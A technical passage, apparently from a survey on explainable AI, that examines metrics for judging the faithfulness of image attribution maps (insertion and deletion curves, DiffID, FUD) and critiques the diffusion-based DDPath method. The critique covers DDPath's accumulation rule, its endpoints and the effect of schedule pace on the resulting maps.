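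Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use synthetic birds from which a program can remove individual parts. The change in output when a part is removed shows how much the classifier depended on it. Photographs don't allow this, since removing a dog's ear leaves a hole that must be filled. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still call the verification of attribution maps an open question. Each available test checks one consequence of faithfulness.

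### Deletion and insertion curves

Sort the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and let $T_k$ be the top fraction $k$ of them. Let $p(S)$ be the classifier's probability for the explained class when the pixels in $S$ keep their original values and a fill, such as black, replaces the rest. The two curves are

$$D(k) = p(\text{all pixels except } T_k), \qquad I(k) = p(T_k).$$

The deletion curve $D$ should fall quickly and the insertion curve $I$ should rise quickly, because both tests start with the most important pixels. Each curve is usually summarized by the area under it as $k$ runs from 0 to 1, so a good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. According to Møller and colleagues, the standard fills are black for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion.

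This example of a deletion curve uses invented numbers. A picture of a corgi has four equal patches: head, body, grass and sky. Map A ranks them in that order, and map B ranks them grass, body, head, sky.

| Share of picture replaced | Probability of "corgi", map A | Probability of "corgi", map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
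| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives map A an area under the curve of $0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.25$. Map B's area is 0.51, so map A is better by this test. The test depends only on the order of the patches, so map A's curve would be the same if it gave the head a million times the score of the body.

### DiffID

DiffID, the main measure in the MA-GIG tests, is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues introduced it in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). Suppose that inserting map A's patches in order gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. The insertion area is then 0.68, and subtracting the deletion area of 0.25 gives a DiffID of 0.43. A random ranking scores zero on average if both curves use the same fill.

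The subtraction should partly cancel any damage that the fill itself does to the output. For every image that shows only the top 30 percent of the pixels, another shows only the bottom 30 percent, and both contain the same amount of fill. Yang and colleagues also fill with the mean color, because black patches create sharp artificial edges. They concede that the metric does not remove the distribution shift completely.

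The insertion or deletion curve alone can be misleading. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG-16, IG had an insertion area of 0.425, far above the 0.227 of a random ranking. But its deletion area was 0.222, almost the same as the random ranking's 0.227.

### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation also tests the sizes of the scores. One replaces a random set $S$ of pixel values with the fill, then records the sum of the attribution scores in $S$ and the drop in the classifier's output. The metric is the correlation between these two numbers over many such sets. Kavak and Wachinger use 100 sets per image, each with 7,526 of the 150,528 values, or about 5 percent.

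If a function has no interactions between pixels and the fill equals the baseline, replacing the pixels in $S$ lowers the output by exactly the sum of their IG scores, and the correlation is 1. With a different fill, the drop no longer equals that sum. In a real classifier, interactions between pixels weaken the match much further, and the best method in Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark averages a correlation of only 0.21.

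### Localization is a different property

The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. It doesn't replace any pixels, so it creates no strange images. But the scoring doesn't use the classifier, so it can't distinguish a map that shows which pixels the classifier relied on from one that only locates objects. For example, a rule that always picked the center pixel would do well on photographs with a large object in the middle.

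RandomLogit tests whether an attribution map depends on the class it is meant to explain. It compares the map for the predicted class with the map for a randomly chosen other class, using structural similarity, an index that equals 1 for identical maps. If the maps for "corgi" and "teapot" are identical, they cannot explain why the classifier chose "corgi". A low score is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because random noise generated separately for each class would also score low.

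Kavak and Wachinger include Deconvolution as a check on the metrics. This older technique passes a class score backward through the network and discards negative signals on the way. They ran it only on ResNet-50, so the fair comparison is with IG on that classifier:

| Method, ResNet-50 | Pointing game (higher is better) | RandomLogit (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
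|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.785 | 0.9999 | −0.003 |
| IG from black | 0.769 | 0.569 | 0.025 |

Deconvolution puts its highest score on the object slightly more often than IG does, but its map barely changes with the class, much like the output of an edge detector. IG's faithfulness correlation is also close to zero, so RandomLogit separates the two methods more clearly. Localization scores, including the box comparisons for Blur IG and Guided IG, are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

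### The fill problem

Deletion and insertion tests run the classifier on images that hardly resemble photographs. An image with half its pixels blacked out looks much like an intermediate image on a Guided IG path. Anyone who distrusts the classifier's gradients on such images has reason to distrust its outputs on them too, so these tests share the flaw that diffusion paths are meant to fix.

In the corgi example, this can reverse the ranking of the two maps. Suppose blacking out part of the grass confuses the classifier, so that map B's probabilities become 0.90, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. Its area drops to 0.225, and map B now scores better than map A, although the classifier never relied on the grass. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated the effect with random masks and concluded that isolating pixels and removing information both contribute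 to the drop in output.

Every common way of filling in removed pixels has a weakness. Blacking out part of a black cat may add evidence for "black cat" (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*). Blur hides detail without eliminating it (*IBO*, 2024). A patch from another photograph looks natural on its own but doesn't match its surroundings. The shape of the hole can also carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the class is the side of the picture where an object appears. If the map correctly marks the object, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole whose position still reveals the class.

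One proposed remedy is to retrain the classifier on masked images so that they fall within its training distribution. That leak matters most here, because the retrained network can learn to predict the class from the masks themselves. Yang and colleagues add a more basic objection, that retraining changes the model whose prediction needs explaining.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the fill for removed regions affects the ranking of attribution methods. When they removed the most important regions first, IG ranked first of three methods with patches from random training images as the fill, but last with a fill generated by a diffusion model. When they removed the least important regions first, IG ranked last with the training-image patches and first with the diffusion fill.

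They then ranked six methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, varying the fill, the number of regions and the classifier. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Taking the difference between the areas under the two curves, which amounts to DiffID with a single fill, reduced the number to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighboring or low-ranked methods. This is good evidence for preferring DiffID to either curve alone, although consistent rankings could still be wrong.

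Because researchers can choose the fill, they can also report only the results that favor their method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows that seemingly innocent changes in settings can substantially alter an evaluation's outcome. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-color and blurred fills, which makes it harder to pick a favorable one.

### FUD: refilling with a diffusion model

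Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion fills kept classifiers more confident in the original class than the other fills did. The result also resembled what happens when a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as separate patches, simply skips the masked ones. Zhu and colleagues build a whole metric on such fills, called FUD after the title of their paper. It works as follows:

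1. Keep the pixels that the map ranks highest and replace the rest with Gaussian noise.
2. Let a diffusion model denoise the picture, and paste the kept pixels back in after every step.
3. During the last 5 percent of the steps, also push the picture away from the explained class.
4. Record the classifier's confidence in that class on the finished picture.
5. Repeat with fewer and fewer kept pixels. A better map keeps the confidence high for longer.

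The third step is there to stop the diffusion model from painting the missing corgi back in. It is classifier guidance with the sign reversed. At each step, the free pixels follow

$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t),$$

where the first term points toward more probable images and comes from the diffusion model. The second is the classifier's gradient for class $y$. Zhu and colleagues leave it out of the early steps because an ordinary classifier's gradient is not meaningful on very noisy images.

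The experiments cover eleven attribution methods, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers. To check realism, Zhu and colleagues measured how well a detector could distinguish the test images from ordinary photographs. With ResNet-50, the detector's AUC was 0.897 on images from standard insertion and deletion and 0.686, closer to chance, on images from FUD. A fill method by Rong and colleagues, which takes little compute, estimates missing pixels from their neighbors and adds noise. It gave an AUC of 0.712, so much of the gain is possible without a diffusion model.

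FUD's curves are also smoother. Zhu and colleagues measured how consistently confidence falls as more pixels are removed, on a scale where 1 means it falls at every step. For IG on ResNet-50, the value rose from 0.22 under the standard test to 0.69 under FUD. FUD takes about four seconds per image with 100 denoising steps.

The rankings change a great deal:

| Method | Rank by FUD | Rank by insertion | Rank by deletion |
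|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based IG | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| IG | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Guided IG | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Iterative Search Attribution | 10 | 1 | 10 |

FUD and insertion both keep the top-ranked pixels and fill in the others, so the two columns differ largely because of the fill. Zhu and colleagues consider the new order more trustworthy. More natural test images are a reason to consider that view, but they don't prove it.

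One of the paper's own measurements suggests that FUD may be biased toward speckled maps. When half the pixels were masked according to IG's map and the diffusion model refilled them, the pictures differed from the originals by a typical error of only about 2 percent of the brightness range. The model had practically restored the pixels that the test was supposed to remove. This is easy with IG's speckled maps because they leave original pixels scattered across the whole picture, while a compact map leaves large holes that are harder to fill.

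The reversed guidance probably comes too late to prevent this. With the usual linear noise schedule, the picture has a weight of 0.985 and the noise 0.17 when the last 5 percent of the steps begin, so most of the content is already visible.

### Could a diffusion-based test favor diffusion-based paths?

Evidence suggests that an explanation can score higher when it fills removed regions the same way the test does. Blücher and colleagues used several fills to compute Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a region over all possible orders. In three of four cases, the explanation that used the same fill as the test scored best. For example, when the test filled holes from the surrounding pixels, the matching explanation scored 0.47 and one based on the mean color scored 0.40. Both beat every other type of explanation, the best of which scored 0.35, so Shapley values led in this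 test even without a matching fill.

A milder version of this concern applies to Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark. They fill with the mean color to avoid matching IG's black baseline, but ImageNet's mean color is close to mid-gray, which is also the average of their noise baselines. The fill could therefore favor noise baselines over black ones, though it gives no obvious advantage to a generated path over a straight path from the same noise.

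A diffusion-based test could add bias if the path and the test used the same generator, because they would share its mistakes about what a natural image looks like. This could happen in practice, since FUD and one of Kavak and Wachinger's path methods both use OpenAI's unconditional 256-pixel diffusion model. Nobody appears to have tested for this bias. None of FUD's eleven methods uses a diffusion path, Blücher and colleagues left diffusion fills out of their matching experiment, and Kavak and Wachinger use only the mean color. A direct test would score a diffusion path and its chord with FUD twice, once with the shared generator and once with an unrelated one. If the path beat the chord only with the shared generator, the test would be biased.

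Evaluation is more circular when a method is trained on the same metric later used to evaluate it. Møller and colleagues openly train an explainer to optimize the insertion curve, and DiffIG, one of the diffusion methods, trains its guidance on the gap between insertion and deletion. A high score on the same curves then mainly shows that the training worked, so metrics not used in training deserve more weight.

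## DDPath: a path sampled by guided denoising

DDPath was the first attribution method to take its waypoints from a diffusion model. Lei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Denoising Diffusion Path* that off-distribution waypoints worsen the gradient noise along a path, so they use the diffusion model to keep the waypoints closer to the training data. An ordinary sampler would produce a new picture, so DDPath uses the photograph being explained in every step.

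### How DDPath makes a waypoint

The inputs are the photograph $x$, the class $y$, the classifier $f$ to be explained and a number of steps $T$. DDPath also needs a pretrained diffusion model and a classifier to guide it. The diffusion model stays frozen, so explaining a photograph involves no training. Kavak and Wachinger set out the sampling rule, which works as follows at step $t$:

1. Give the photograph to the diffusion model, which predicts a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a variance $\Sigma_\theta(x)$ for a denoising step.
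2. At the current waypoint $x_t$, compute the gradient of the guiding classifier's log-probability for class $y$.
3. Combine the two into a guided mean,
$$\hat\mu_t = \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)\,\mu_\theta(x) + \frac{t}{T}\,\Sigma_\theta(x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$
4. Draw the next waypoint from a Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_\theta(x)$.
5. Take the gradient of $f$ at the waypoint and add it to a running total.

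The path is piecewise linear, with straight segments connecting consecutive waypoints. *Denoising Diffusion Path* describes the samples on each segment as centered around the target image, with noise that gradually decreases along the path.

DDPath's sampling differs from standard classifier guidance in two ways. In a standard run, the diffusion model takes the current noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner one, which gets most of its content and remaining noise from the image before it. In DDPath, the mean always comes from the photograph, and only the classifier gradient links successive waypoints. The noise is also drawn afresh at each waypoint, so the waypoints are more like separate noisy pictures based on one photograph than steps in a denoising run.

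The second difference is that DDPath takes a weighted mixture of the predicted mean and the classifier's correction, whereas the standard guidance rule adds the correction to the whole mean. In DDPath, the photograph's weight therefore falls as the correction's weight rises. Lei and colleagues also tried other weights.

Using the photograph in every step keeps the waypoints tied to the right picture, but it also gives the diffusion model an input unlike those it was trained on. Training images carry the amount of noise that belongs to their step, whereas here a clean photograph is presented as a very noisy image. DDPath thus avoids giving the classifier off-distribution images, as intended, but does so by giving one to the diffusion model.

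DDPath may not need the diffusion model. A sampler normally needs a network because the final image is unknown, but here the final image is the photograph, so the forward formula $\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$ can produce a version of it at any noise level without a network. DDPath's waypoints differ from these mixtures only through the network's predicted mean and variance, the classifier gradient and the weights. To justify using the diffusion model, a test would have to show that these differences improve the attribution map.

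### Rising confidence along the path

To support the design, Lei and colleagues plot the classifier's probability for the target class, which they reason should rise as evidence accumulates. In their example, the probability rises with some fluctuation along the DDPath waypoints, but it does not rise steadily for IG or SmoothGrad.

The comparison favors DDPath by construction, since the guidance term moves each waypoint in the direction that increases the guiding classifier's probability of the target class. If the explained classifier largely agrees with the guiding classifier, its confidence should also tend to rise. An adversarial attack would also produce a rising confidence curve, so the curve shows that the guidance works but not that the waypoints are natural.

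### Combinations with IG, Blur IG and Guided IG

Lei and colleagues present DDPath as an addition to existing methods and test three combinations: DDPath-IG, DDPath-BlurIG and DDPath-GIG. DDPath-IG, the easiest to understand, replaces IG's straight path with DDPath's and keeps IG's rule for accumulating gradients.

Blur IG and Guided IG are harder to combine with another path because each method is defined by its own path. Blur IG multiplies the gradient by $\tfrac14\nabla^2 L$, the rate at which a pixel changes as the photograph sharpens. This factor gives the correct displacement only along the blur path. If the gradients come from diffusion samples but the factor still comes from the blur, the result is not an integral along any single path, and completeness fails.

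Guided IG moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, always toward their final values. A diffusion sample changes every pixel at once, both toward and away from those values, so adding such samples to Guided IG makes the path non-monotone. The combined method can still produce a useful map, but it loses the guarantees that depend on a monotone path.

### The published tests

The main experiment applies the insertion and deletion tests to photographs from the ImageNet validation set. It compares DDPath with IG, SmoothGrad, Blur IG, Guided IG and Guided Backprop, an older technique that discards negative signals while passing a score back through the network. Lei and colleagues also summarize each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. They show maps for two standard classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. *Denoising Diffusion Path* reports clearer maps and better scores than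 traditional path-based methods.

The subtraction resembles DiffID, but the insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph. If the deletion test uses a different fill, the subtraction no longer cancels the distortion that the fill causes in the output. Neither curve measures whether the scores add up to the right total.

The second experiment is the pointing game on the 2017 validation set of MS COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labeled objects. Lei and colleagues compared IG, Blur IG and Guided IG with and without DDPath, and found that the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box more often with DDPath. COCO scenes often contain several objects away from the center, so guessing the center works less well than on ImageNet, but a hit is still only weak evidence of faithfulness.

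Lei and colleagues also compared diffusion models with resolutions from 64 by 64 to 512 by 512 pixels, and the higher-resolution models gave maps with finer detail. Those models may represent natural images better, but the difference in resolution could also explain the result. A 64-by-64 color image has 12,288 values, about 8 percent of the 150,528 that a standard classifier takes in. Enlarging the image can't restore the missing texture, so the classifier's gradients are computed on an image with less fine detail. To separate the two explanations, one could shrink a higher-resolution model's waypoints to 64 by 64 and enlarge them again before taking the gradients.

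Each of these tests changes several things at once. DDPath adds noise, a generator and classifier guidance, and its printed algorithm also accumulates gradients differently from IG, so a better score doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Where the path ends

*Denoising Diffusion Path* claims that the method satisfies the essential axioms for attribution. Completeness requires the path to end at the photograph and the sum to include the displacements. Kavak and Wachinger find problems with the method on both points.

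The sampling rule never sets the last waypoint equal to $x$, and neither end of the schedule guarantees an exact match. At $t = 0$, the rule draws from a Gaussian around $\mu_\theta(x)$, the model's prediction for the photograph, which generally differs from the photograph itself. At $t = T$, the mean no longer includes the photograph's term. Kavak and Wachinger accept that centering the samples on the target may bring the path close to it in practice.

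Suppose the classifier's output is 0.90 for the photograph, 0.82 for the last sample and 0.00 for the first. Even if the integral along the sampled path is exact, the attribution scores add up to 0.82. They account for all of the output for the last sample, which is a slightly different picture, but not for the remaining 0.08 of the output for the photograph.

Adding the photograph as a final waypoint corrects the total, but it could also put speckle back into the map. The displacement along the extra segment is the photograph minus the last sample, which is largely leftover noise with the sign reversed, and each pixel's share of the missing 0.08 is proportional to that noise.

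### Gradients without displacements

The second problem affects every pixel's score. *Denoising Diffusion Path* defines attribution by the usual path integral, but according to Kavak and Wachinger, its printed algorithm returns

$$A_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_t),$$

the plain average of the gradients. The step displacement $x_{t+1,i} - x_{t,i}$ is missing. Kavak and Wachinger's counterexample has a single variable and the function $f(x) = x$, whose gradient is 1 everywhere. The algorithm returns 1 for any list of waypoints. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1/2, the output has changed by only 1/2.

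The paper also contains a formula for the accumulation with $(t/T)\,x_t$ in place of the displacement, but this doesn't give the right answer either. If $x_t$ moves from 0 to 1/2 in $T$ equal steps, then $x_t = t/(2T)$ and the terms are $(t/T)^2/2$. For large $T$, their average is about 1/6 and their sum is about $T/6$, which grows as the path gets finer.

One might hope that the missing factor only rescales the map. With several pixels, it can also change their order and their signs. Take $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$, which has no interactions, so every path gives the same contributions:

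| Pixel | Baseline | Input | Contribution on any path | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1 |

The output rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the contributions add up to this change of 2. The average gradients add up to 6. The average gradient is largest for $x_2$, which accounts for little of the change, and is positive for $x_3$, which lowered the output. A deletion test that replaces removed features with their baseline values would give this ranking a poor score, because removing $x_2$ lowers the output by only 0.3, while removing $x_1$ lowers it by 2.

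For IG, the omission would be easy to repair. A pixel moves by the same amount at every step along the straight path, so one can average its gradients first and multiply by $x_i - x'_i$ afterwards, as many programs do. Along DDPath's sampled path, a pixel moves by a different amount at every step and often reverses direction, so multiplying its averaged gradient by a single factor cannot recover the path integral.

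The average gradient also depends on how the waypoints are spaced along the path, whereas the path integral does not. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with the path running from 0 to 2, half of the evenly spaced waypoints lie where the gradient is 1, so the average is 0.5. If nine-tenths of the waypoints lie beyond 1, where the gradient is 0, the average falls to 0.1. The output changes by 1 in both cases. A schedule that places more waypoints in one region can therefore change a DDPath map, even if the route stays the same and the number of steps is unlimited.

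One apparent benefit of dropping the displacement is that an average of gradients can highlight a black cat whichever path the gradients come from, because no factor sets the scores of its dark pixels to zero. If DDPath's maps show dark objects better than IG's do, the accumulation rule, rather than the path, could be the reason.

Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark gives some idea of how much the displacement matters on real photographs. One of its methods is the plain gradient with its sign. Another, Input×Gradient, multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value. Since the pixel values run from −1 to 1, this amounts to multiplying by the displacement from mid-gray. The scores below are averages over three collections of photographs and two classifiers:

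| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | 0.254 | 0.244 | −0.008 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 |
| IG from black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |

The multiplication improves all three scores. The absolute gradient, which ignores the sign, has a better insertion score than IG but is worse on the other two measures. A plain sensitivity map can therefore score well on insertion even though it omits the displacement and doesn't divide up the output in any meaningful way. None of these methods averages gradients over a noisy path, so DDPath's scores can't be predicted from the table.

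### The resemblance to SmoothGrad

Kavak and Wachinger describe the printed algorithm as a version of SmoothGrad that follows a noisy trajectory. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds independent Gaussian noise to $n$ copies of the photograph and averages the gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \sigma z_k).$$

With many copies, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at $x$ is the average output over noisy versions of $x$. This helps somewhat when the output has levelled off. In the ReLU example, the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. With $\sigma = 0.5$, about 2 percent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.02. With $\sigma = 1$, it gives 0.16. Neither value is close to the total change of 1. SmoothGrad isn't meant to match that change,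 since it has no baseline and measures sensitivity near the photograph.

The averaging also explains why the maps look cleaner. If the gradient errors in different copies are independent, averaging 100 copies reduces their typical size by a factor of 10. Errors at neighboring points on IG's straight path are much less independent, so averaging over them helps less. DDPath draws fresh noise for every waypoint, so it should benefit from averaging as SmoothGrad does. We would therefore expect less speckle in its maps even if the waypoints were no more natural than ordinary noisy photographs.

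SmoothGrad centers every noisy copy on the unchanged photograph and uses one noise level, whereas DDPath varies the weight of the photograph and steers the samples toward the target class. To compare DDPath with simple noise, Lei and colleagues tested it against SmoothGrad and against IG, Blur IG and Guided IG with added noise. They report that DDPath did better on insertion and on the accuracy information curve, which plots the classifier's accuracy against the amount of image information revealed.

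That result is evidence against the idea that any noise would work as well. It doesn't show that the diffusion model is responsible for the improvement, because DDPath also differs from the noisy competitors in its weights, its steering and possibly its accumulation rule. A closer control would use the same noise levels, the same weights on the photograph and the same plain average, but build the waypoints by formula. A second control would add the classifier steering. If DDPath did better than both, the diffusion model's predictions would be the likely cause.

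### What a corrected sum would need

A version of DDPath with completeness needs four changes:

1. Keep the first noisy image and use it as the baseline, since its class score enters the total.
2. Add the real photograph as the last waypoint.
3. Multiply each gradient, pixel by pixel, by the displacement to the next waypoint.
4. Add the products without dividing by the number of steps.

Later methods show that this is practical. MA-GIG fixes both endpoints and uses the displacements. Kim and colleagues call the result an approximation to the integral along the corrected path. With 200 steps on ResNet18, the gap between MA-GIG's summed scores and the true change in output was 10 percent smaller than Guided IG's on ImageNet, and 31 to 33 percent smaller on flowers and pets.

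DDPath would face a larger approximation error because its noise is fresh at every step. Take $f(x) = x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$, and a path from 0 to 1, so that the true change is 0.5. For any list of waypoints between these endpoints,

$$\sum_k x_k\,(x_{k+1} - x_k) = \frac12 - \frac12\sum_k (x_{k+1} - x_k)^2 .$$

On a smooth path, the last sum shrinks as the steps get shorter. But if each intermediate waypoint has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the squared difference between neighbors averages about $2s^2$ however many steps there are, so the error is about $-Ts^2$. With $s = 0.1$ and 100 steps, the error is about −1, and the sum is about −0.5 instead of 0.5. With 1,000 steps, the error is about −10. Following the usual advice to take more steps until the scores add up would therefore increase the error.

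Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each segment, known as the trapezoidal rule, removes the error in this example:

$$\sum_k \tfrac12\,(x_k + x_{k+1})(x_{k+1} - x_k) = \tfrac12\,(1^2 - 0^2) = \tfrac12 .$$

Kavak and Wachinger use this rule for the generated paths in their experiments, with the photograph fixed as the final waypoint. The rule is exact only when the gradient changes linearly along each segment. An image classifier's gradient may not, so results from a corrected DDPath would still need to include the gap between the summed scores and the change in output.

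Correcting the sum restores some of the axioms and leaves others out of reach:

| Property | Exact integral with fixed endpoints | Printed average |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | No |
| Zero score for irrelevant pixels | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes, for the same random draws | Yes, for the same random draws |
| Linearity | Only if the explained classifier does not steer the path | Only if the explained classifier does not steer the path |
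| Independence from pace | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity(a) | Can fail | Can fail |

Linearity holds if a separate classifier steers the samples, because every explained network then gets the same waypoints. If the explained network steers its own path, linearity can fail because two networks and their sum can have three different paths, as in Guided IG. Sensitivity(a) can fail for the corrected integral because the path doubles back. For the average, it can fail even with one variable. If the output rises by 3 and then falls by 1 equally steeply, a path that spends equal time on both parts gives a score of zero, although the output has risen by 2.

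It is hard to know which version produced the published results because Lei and colleagues released no official code, as they confirmed in a statement filed with the conference. Their program may have included displacements that the printed algorithm omits, and the experiments would then have tested a sounder method than the paper describes. If the program followed the printed algorithm, the insertion and deletion scores are for a noisy average of gradients, and the path-integral argument doesn't apply to them.

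Independent results are also scarce. Kavak and Wachinger leave DDPath out of their benchmark of 15 methods. Kim and colleagues describe it in the Spectral IG paper but leave it out of their comparison, and they also omit it from their tests of MA-GIG. The DiffIG team, which developed a later diffusion method, had to write its own implementation of DDPath. Any such implementation has to use either the integral in the DDPath paper's definition or the average in its algorithm, so its scores depend on that choice as well as on the method.

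## How schedule weights set the mean and variance along the path

In a diffusion method, the schedule weights set how much image and how much noise each waypoint contains. They determine the path's route through the space of images and how fast it moves along that route. The exact path integral depends only on the route, but DDPath's printed average of gradients also depends on the speed.

### Changing the pace

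Take a fixed path $\gamma(v)$ and traverse it at a different pace, $\tilde\gamma(u) = \gamma(s(u))$, where $s$ is a smooth function with $s(0)=0$ and $s(1)=1$. The chain rule multiplies every pixel's speed by $s'(u)$, so

$$\tilde\Phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(s(u))\big)\,\gamma_i'(s(u))\,s'(u)\,du = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(v)\big)\,\gamma_i'(v)\,dv = \Phi_i .$$

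The second step substitutes $v = s(u)$. The proof doesn't require $s$ to increase, because retracing part of the path backward subtracts exactly the attribution gained there, and moving forward again adds it back.

The pace does affect the error of a finite sum, but that error disappears as the number of steps grows. If one drops the displacements and averages the gradients, the result instead approaches

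$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(s(u))\big)\,du .$$

Here $s'(u)$ is missing, so each stretch of the path counts in proportion to the number of waypoints in it.

For example, take $f = x_1 + x_2^2$ and the chord from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The variables don't interact, and each contributes exactly 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is always 1, so its average is 1 at any pace. The results for $x_2$ are:

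| Position after a fraction $u$ of the steps | Exact integral | Sum with 20 steps | Average gradient, unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2$ (slow start) | 1 | 0.933 | 0.67 |
| $u$ (even pace) | 1 | 0.950 | 1.00 |
| $\sqrt{u}$ (fast start) | 1 | 0.913 | 1.33 |

By the average, $x_2$ ranks below $x_1$, level with it or above it, depending only on the pace.

Pace also affects a path's kinetic energy, the average of its squared speed, which some methods based on optimal transport try to minimize. Kavak and Wachinger note that changing the pace along a chord can increase its energy without limit while leaving its attributions the same. At the pace $u^p$, the energy is $p^2/(2p-1)$ times its value at constant pace, or about 5.3 times for $p = 10$. Two paths can therefore differ in energy and still produce the same attribution map.

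### The arc and the chord

The squares of a standard diffusion model's weights on the image $x$ and the noise $\epsilon$ add up to 1, so one can write the weights as a sine and a cosine:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \cos\theta\;\epsilon + \sin\theta\;x, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 90^\circ .$$

For a fixed image and fixed noise, every schedule of this type follows the same arc, and changing $a_t$ changes only the pace along it. With the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of 0.28 halfway through a 1,000-step denoising run. The first 500 steps cover about 16 of the arc's 90 degrees, and the last 500 cover the rest. A schedule with equal angular steps would cover 45 degrees in each half. The exact integral would give the same attribution map for both schedules because they follow the same arc.

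Flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, usually train on mixtures of data and noise with weights $1-u$ and $u$. These mixtures lie on the straight line between the data point and the noise sample, so switching to them changes the integration path.

The arc is known as variance-preserving. If the pixel values and the noise are independent and both have variance 1, the mixture has variance $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ throughout. On the chord, the variance falls to one half at the midpoint. Apart from this, the two routes pass through the same pictures:

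$$\cos\theta\;\epsilon + \sin\theta\;x = (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)\,\big[(1-u)\,\epsilon + u\,x\big], \qquad u = \frac{\sin\theta}{\cos\theta + \sin\theta}.$$

Each image on the arc is an image on the chord with every pixel value multiplied by a single number between 1 and 1.41. With pixel values from −1 to 1, zero is mid-gray, so this multiplication raises the contrast. It may bring the contrast closer to that of the classifier's training images, but the ratio of noise to image stays the same.

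The change in contrast is enough to alter the scores. Take $f = x_1x_2$, with the noise at $(0,1)$ and the image at $(1,1)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. On the chord, $x_2$ stays at 1, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. On the arc, $x_1 = \sin\theta$ and $x_2 = \cos\theta + \sin\theta$, which gives

$$\Phi_1 = \int_0^{\pi/2} (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac12 + \frac{\pi}{4} \approx 1.285,$$

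$$\Phi_2 = \int_0^{\pi/2} \sin\theta\,(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)\,d\theta = \frac12 - \frac{\pi}{4} \approx -0.285 .$$

The scores still add up to 1, but $x_2$ now has a negative score even though its value is the same in the noise and the image. Along the arc, $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.41 and then falls back to 1. The rise adds only 0.107 to its score because $x_1$ is still small, and the fall subtracts 0.393 because $x_1$ is large by then.

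The amount that moves from $x_2$ to $x_1$, 0.285, is the area between the arc and the chord. Kavak and Wachinger derive a general version of this relationship. Let $H(r,u)$ be a family of paths with the same endpoints, which changes smoothly from one path to another as $r$ increases. Then

$$\frac{d\Phi_i}{dr} = \sum_{j \ne i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\left(\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial r}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u} - \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial u}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial r}\right) du .$$

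The second derivative measures how strongly pixels $i$ and $j$ interact. The bracket measures how fast the path sweeps out area in the plane of those two pixels as it changes shape. Credit moves between the two pixels only if both quantities are nonzero. Changing only the speed along the path sweeps out no area, so each pixel's credit stays the same.

### Why a learned run can leave the arc

The arc formula assumes a fixed image and fixed noise. A sampler re-estimates both at every step, so a deterministic run stays on the arc only if those estimates don't change.

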